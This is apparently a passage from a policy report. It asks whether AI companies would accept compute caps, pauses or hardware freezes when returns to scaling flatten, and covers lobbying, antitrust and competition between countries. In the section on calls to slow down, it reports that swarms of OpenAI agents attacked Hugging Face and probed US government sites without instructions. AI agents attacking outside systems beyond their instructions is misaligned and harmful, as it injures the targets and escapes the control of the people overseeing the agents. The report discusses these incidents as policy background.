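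The fear is reasonable for compute caps, because governments would have to keep lowering them as algorithms improved. A regulator might also add duties unrelated to scale. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, warned in August 2026 that a federal AI agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A queue would delay a slightly better model as long as a much better one, though the firm would lose less from the delay.

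A company can also support a mild rule because it fears a stricter one. If blocking the cap in the example angered voters enough to raise the chance of a hardware cap to 50%, blocking it would cost the company $5 billion on average, while accepting it would cost $2.1 billion. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others set. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing at the time to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

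The last reason comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a limit costs five companies $1 billion each and is worth $30 to each of 300 million people. The public gains $9 billion and the companies lose $5 billion, but each company will pay for lobbyists and hardly any citizen will. If a plateau divides every figure by 20, each company has less reason to spend on lobbying but still has about 33 million times as much at stake as each citizen.

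Olson's argument is weaker when the public is already angry. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). People who live beside a data centre have far more than $30 at stake, so these votes are better evidence of resistance to a building boom than of support for a cap on training runs.

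### What the industry fought in 2024 and 2026

California's SB 1047 is the closest thing to a test of premise 4 during flat returns. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it in the summer of 2024, although it set no ceiling on training runs and few if any models had passed the threshold. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models.

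OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely moved since GPT-4, so low returns evidently did not make the company relaxed about rules for large runs. The case is imperfect evidence, because OpenAI probably still expected a much larger model to do better, and companies mostly disliked the liability and the state-by-state regulation, which would have burdened them even if no run ever crossed the threshold. Resistance was also not universal. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it.

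By 2026 both sides of the argument had campaign money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on American elections), started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan reports that it wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it spend none of the money on elections.

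By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including more than $21 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Like SB 1047, the act sets no ceiling on training runs. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, about a twelfth of its original fund, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The money may have helped defeat Bores, but it may not have set back the policy, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

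AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the whole election cycle, which is little compared with what the companies have at stake. In the earlier example, a $100 million campaign pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the cap by 2.5 percentage points during rapid progress, or by 4.8 points in a plateau. A plateau would therefore make companies somewhat less willing to fund such campaigns, but a modest reduction in the odds of a cap would still justify the expense.

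It is doubtful that the campaigns have even that effect. Most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to Sledge, only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, and campaign finance experts thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. These events confirm that some in the industry will pay to fight rules that forbid nothing, but because they happened during rapid progress, they cannot show what the industry would do after a plateau.

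### Calls to slow down while returns were steep

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the heads of several leading companies endorsed slower development. Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow their models' capability gains. Musk, whose company SpaceX owns an AI developer, replied that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the development of frontier models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

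Premise 4 alone would not predict this, because models were improving quickly and each company had more to lose from slowing down than in 2024. Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind, both about danger. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets without instructions. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Axios reports that Altman told an interviewer the summer attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

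OpenAI has gone beyond statements and stopped some of its own work. In August, it said it had halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It wrote that the stronger security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports a second halt in late September, which OpenAI said it would lift only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

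In November Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed that developers agree on the limits, perhaps measured by perplexity, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) quotes their claim that the September halt came "at a real competitive cost", but OpenAI has published no figure for it.

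A company might pause when progress is fast but not when it is slow. Suppose a pause costs $1 billion in delayed products and $100 million in security work, and lowers by 3 percentage points the chance of an accident that would cost the company $50 billion. The company would spend $1.1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1.5 billion. In a plateau, suppose the delay costs only a twentieth as much and the pause prevents only a twentieth as much risk, but the security work costs the same. The company would then spend $150 million to avoid an expected loss of $75 million, so it would keep training. This is the symmetry objection applied to a company instead of a society.

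The pauses are still limited evidence against premise 4. They were short, they followed embarrassing failures in OpenAI's own systems, and the company could end them at any time. Cost may also explain why the companies gave up so little. Berkowitz remarks that the choice may be "between historic riches and slightly less historic riches", and Amodei wanted to slow down without "sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei sees coordination partly as a way to make caution cheaper, so his reasoning matches premise 4 except that the savings come from coordination.

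### Binding rules and voluntary promises

The measures that companies accepted or proposed in 2026 did not include a legal cap on training compute. The binding ones came from the government and affected model releases.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Imposed by the US government; later eased for Anthropic |
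| OpenAI's halts to training | Voluntary |
| Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary |
| A slower pace agreed between companies | Proposed |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Proposed, with no first limit, inspector or penalty |
| Amodei's five principles for a federal law | Proposed; Anthropic has taken first steps voluntarily |

Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Companies can evidently operate under binding restrictions even when the restricted products are very valuable, but these cases do not show that they would accept such restrictions voluntarily.

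In September Amodei committed Anthropic to only the first of the essay's three steps, giving outside evaluators the access an employee has. Within hours, Altman promised to do the same. The other two steps depend on rival companies and foreign governments. In the second essay, in November, Amodei says a federal law should include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a rule for pacing the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that the law should mostly be a floor, leaving states free to go further. This is close to the opposite of what Leading the Future wants, and it means Anthropic's chief executive is willing to risk stricter rules later.

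Brockman's position is less clear, since he helped fund the campaign for light regulation and then called for shared limits. These positions are compatible if he objects mainly to conflicting state laws. OpenAI's leaders have also been inconsistent about how much they need their rivals to cooperate. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, recalls Altman saying that no company should let its safety depend on what rivals do, while according to the November proposal, careful companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI asks for common standards on "when development should slow or stop", though agreement may be slow. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has taken staff through three proposals that the industry has discussed, and predicts a "reality check".

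### The antitrust obstacle

A joint pause is the cheapest kind of restraint, but it is legally risky in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. The standard example is an agreement among competitors to limit output, and Felstead points out that a joint pause would, in form, be such an agreement.

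The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and tell the others, who would then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract among the companies carries the most risk. Having each company sign separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. A pause would need commitment, notification, verification and penalties to work, and Felstead notes that these would also prove to a court that the competitors had made a deal.

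Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more receptive to an argument about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

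A plateau could make the legal problem worse. In the earlier example, two companies that agreed to skip the larger run would each save $4 billion, and their customers would go without a slightly better model. If that model was not dangerous, a court could reasonably conclude that the companies had agreed to avoid the cost of competing.

Amodei has asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. The European Union has no equivalent, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and its only recent safe harbour for standards among competitors covers sustainability (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Some critics distrust the request, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". A law that ordered developers to stop at a stated threshold would largely remove the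 antitrust problem, since they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. In September, however, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Anthropic has moved away from the idea of a full halt. In June 2026 its research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". By November he opposed any stop or pause. Anthropic was putting off its next pretraining run at the time, but a company can delay one run for its own reasons and still oppose a general pause.

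Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. The September essay had already said that democracies could slow down by no more than the length of the American lead over China.

If progress of every kind stalled, the first two reasons would be much weaker, because a pause would delay few benefits and a rival that kept training would gain little. Amodei's main argument for slowing down, that AI is improving too fast for safety work to keep up, would also be much weaker. The third reason does not depend on returns. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, so its stated condition for a complete halt is danger, not falling returns from larger models.

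## Whether a limit preserves the leading developers' advantage

A limit on AI may preserve the lead of the companies and countries that are ahead when it takes effect. That would give them a selfish reason to support it, especially in a plateau, when they can no longer extend their lead by training larger models. Whether a limit protects them depends on its design. It could set one ceiling for every training run, freeze each actor's hardware at its present level, or stop new data centres from being built.

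### One ceiling, a hardware freeze and a building halt

Suppose a leader has enough hardware for a training run of 100 units and a follower has enough for 10. Without a limit, each expands fourfold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's computing power grew in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The follower never catches up. After two years, the leader has 1,600 units and the follower has 160.

If a treaty sets a ceiling of 100 units for every run, the follower reaches it after t years, where

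10 · 4^t = 100

This gives t = log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A follower growing at that rate would need 2.5 years. Under a freeze on present hardware, the follower stays at 10 units and never reaches the leader's level.

A halt to new data centres allows work to continue on sites already under construction. In the table, those sites have tripled the leader's capacity and doubled the follower's after two years.

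| Rule | Largest possible run (leader, follower) | Total hardware (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,600 and 160 | 1,600 and 160 |
| One ceiling of 100 for every run | 100 and 100 | 1,600 and 160 |
| Freeze on present hardware | 100 and 10 | 100 and 10 |
| Halt to new data centres | 300 and 20 | 300 and 20 |

The common ceiling is the only rule that helps the follower, and it equalises only the largest training run. The leader still has ten times as many chips for running experiments and serving customers. A lower ceiling would help the follower sooner, and a ceiling of 10 units would equalise their largest runs from the first day. The draft treaty's ceiling would also have this immediate effect, because DeepSeek has already trained a model with more compute than it allows.

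A building halt would mainly benefit the owners of existing data centres, who are often not the developers of the best models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also reports that OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. If demand kept growing and nobody could build, rents would rise and some of the developers' profits would go to the data centre owners. Google, for example, would collect higher rent from Anthropic, a competitor. Start-ups without long leases would be hurt most by the higher rents.

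Owners could still put newer chips in old buildings, but that is a slow way to catch up. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its computing power grew fourfold, so better hardware multiplied computing power by only about 1.3 a year. At that rate, the follower in the example would take eight years to reach the leader's present level, and the leader's computing power would have grown in the meantime.

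### Current gaps between developers and countries

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model first matched each open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until the next release, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

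Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at four months between January and May 2026, and at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though Mozilla adds that the gap resets with every release cycle.

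Dan Wang's Freedom Frequency essay *America and China* puts the American lead over Chinese labs at six to nine months. That is longer than Kimi's 93 days, perhaps partly because Raschka counts only public models, and labs may reach the same scores earlier in private.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are less powerful models. The gap in ownership is wider still, as Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

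Chinese labs are therefore only months behind with about a seventh of the compute. The gap in private AI investment is larger than the gap in compute. The Next Web (2026) reports $285.9 billion in a year in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, and a 2.7% performance gap between the two countries' best models.

A narrow gap between the leader's models and its followers' is weak evidence that extra compute brings little improvement, because followers can also learn from the leader's models. A follower that trains on a leader's answers gets some of the benefit of the leader's compute without having that compute itself. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts said this was not the only explanation for the companies' efficiency.

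### What keeps a leader ahead in a plateau

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms, which increase the performance each training dollar buys. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect gives each developer a better model for the same money, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead even as their older capabilities spread.

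Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a model with a capability of 100, a follower spends $100 million on one with a capability of 90, and a tenfold gain in efficiency adds 10 points. That gain brings the follower to 100 and the leader to 110. In a plateau where a tenfold gain adds only one point above 100, the follower still reaches 100, but the leader reaches only 101. The access effect is as large as before, but the leader's performance effect is only a tenth as large.

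A plateau therefore shrinks a lead built on scale even without a limit. Pilz and colleagues call the extreme case a performance ceiling and give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Once a lead has shrunk to one point, a cap on every developer's training runs cannot hurt the leader or help the follower much. The leader's remaining advantages are its methods, data, customers and capacity to serve them, which a training cap does not equalise.

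Methods spread only if someone publishes, leaks or rediscovers them. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's detailed 2019 account of GPT-2 with its 2023 account of GPT-4, which revealed almost nothing about the design. If leaders keep better methods secret, followers benefit less from the access effect, whether or not compute is capped.

Customers also supply data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by using feedback from users directly in reinforcement learning. Even with equal training compute, a company with 100 million conversations a day would see a one-in-a-million fault about 100 times a day, while a company with 10 million would see it about 10 times.

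The leaders also earn far more revenue. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Pilz and colleagues expect some leaders to keep their customers after losing their technical edge, for instance by building models into products that people already use. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Mozilla puts the best open model three index points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. In a plateau, more customers might decide that a three-point lead isn't worth the higher price.

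A hardware freeze would protect the leaders from those customers' decisions. Suppose a leader has a million chips, a follower has 100,000, their models are equally good, and each chip serves 50 customers. At full capacity, the leader has 50 million customers and the follower has 5 million. The follower then cuts its price, and 20 million of the leader's customers want to switch. Under a common cap on training runs, the follower could buy the 400,000 chips it needs to serve them, but under a hardware freeze it would have to turn them away. The objection that limits protect incumbents is therefore much stronger against a freeze than against a common cap. Flat returns make it stronger still, because the leader no longer has a better model to keep its customers.

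A small lead in quality remains valuable in a few markets. Pilz and colleagues mention algorithmic trading and lawsuits, where beating an opponent matters more than absolute performance. A leader in such a market might pay for a larger run that improved performance by only one point, so it would lose more from a limit on all developers than we would expect from the plateau alone.

Letting a developer stay ahead may also improve safety. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to find most dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments and companies time to prepare before those capabilities spread. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. A lag of six or seven months in cybersecurity gives defenders some time to use a stronger closed model first. If a common ceiling brought all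 developers to the same level and a new method then ended the plateau, several of them might reach the next dangerous capability at the same time. This is a good reason to value a lead if the leader tests its models and shares warnings, but it does not justify protecting the leader's sales.

### Who sets the pace

Karpf objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone should go. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slower pace, and Karpf argues that all the proposals in Amodei's essay benefit the company, which could revise them once they interfered with its plans. One example is the request that government require rivals to adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already uses.

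Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators can stay independent. If a company's engineers earn five times as much as the evaluators working beside them, the evaluators will eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, Karpf expects a relationship closer to the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

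This is an objection to self-regulation, so a compute cap set and enforced by a government would avoid much of it, though some would still apply if the leader helped to choose the cap. A cap of 100 units of compute would not affect a company that planned no run above 80, but it might greatly harm a rival that relied on larger runs. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP might suit Anthropic, for example, since most of its 2026 models used less compute, although the company has recommended a stricter threshold for regulation.

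Compliance costs can also favour large companies. Audits costing $20 million a year would take 0.03% of a company's revenue if it earned $65 billion and 4% if it earned $500 million. An exemption for small developers, which Amodei supports, would remove most of that difference.

Amodei says developers can coordinate their pacing without losing their commercial advantage, and without the United States losing its lead in AI. A competitor that is behind could read this as a promise that the ranking will stay the same.

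A promise to preserve the leaders' advantage would be hard to keep if only the leaders slowed down. Suppose a leader and a follower each gain 10 points a year, and the follower is three months, or 2.5 points, behind. If the leader slows to 5 points a year and the follower does not, the follower catches up in six months. To preserve the lead, a limit would have to slow Chinese and open-weight developers as well, unless they depended so much on copying the leaders that they slowed down anyway. In a plateau, the leader would give up less progress by slowing down, but its lead would also shrink even without an agreement.

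Competition law offers another way to restrain the leaders. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could enforce existing rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. This would not require a cap, or an antitrust exemption that let competitors agree on one. For competition, a hardware freeze is the most troubling design because each company keeps its share of capacity, as under a cartel's quotas. Governments could let companies trade their allowances so that a company behind the leaders could expand if it had better methods, but the companies with the most revenue could outbid the rest.

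Open-model developers, by contrast, want to be able to build and own a model without anyone's permission. Mozilla's examples include speech models for the Māori language and a Swiss national model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers. A high ceiling on training runs would not affect such projects, but a hardware freeze might, since the next Swiss model could need a larger public computer.

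Open releases also reduce the leaders' advantage directly. Once one developer publishes a model at the common ceiling, everyone else can use it without paying for a training run. A rule against publishing weights would therefore protect closed developers more than the ceiling would. Such a rule might still be justified for a dangerous model.

### Countries that start behind

A freeze at present levels would leave China with about a seventh of the compute that the United States has. Chinese leaders could reasonably see this as permanent inferiority, particularly while the United States was also restricting chip sales. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also fixed unequal shares, in that case of warship tonnage, and Japan gave notice 12 years later that it would withdraw.

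But China might be worse off without a hardware freeze. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. If the leader's compute in the first example grows fourfold a year and the follower's only 2.5-fold, the gap widens from 10 to 1 to about 26 to 1 in two years, whereas a freeze would hold it at 10 to 1. A freeze can therefore benefit a follower that is losing ground, but one that expects to catch up will see it as a way to keep it behind.

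China's government may well expect to catch up. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan describes an aggressive drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A hardware freeze would stop China from installing the chips this drive is meant to produce. Chan adds that China, short of compute, concentrates on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. A ceiling on training runs would interfere little with those aims, but a hardware freeze would limit how many factories, robots and customers Chinese models could serve, even if returns to scaling were flat.

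A common ceiling is thus the easier design for China to accept. The drawback for the United States is that China could catch up, and in Gan's model a pause is harder to sustain between two equal rivals than between a leader and a follower.

The campaign group PauseAI expects China to want an international pause if the treaty guarantees that other countries will stop too and is adequately enforced. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes this view and separately estimates that concrete safety demands short of a pause would change the race by perhaps 1–2%. PauseAI's expectation is reasonable if China fears the technology or thinks it is falling behind. If China thinks it is catching up, a pause would require it to give up the lead it hoped to win, even if other countries also stopped.

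A freeze would hold other countries at even lower levels of compute. If the United States has 72% of AI compute and China has 10%, all other countries share about 18%, although they have nearly four-fifths of the world's population. An agreement between the United States and China could exempt countries below a stated amount of compute and let them build up to it. That would address part of their objection to a freeze, but inspectors would have more data centres to monitor, and American and Chinese companies would have a reason to move their chips to the exempt countries.
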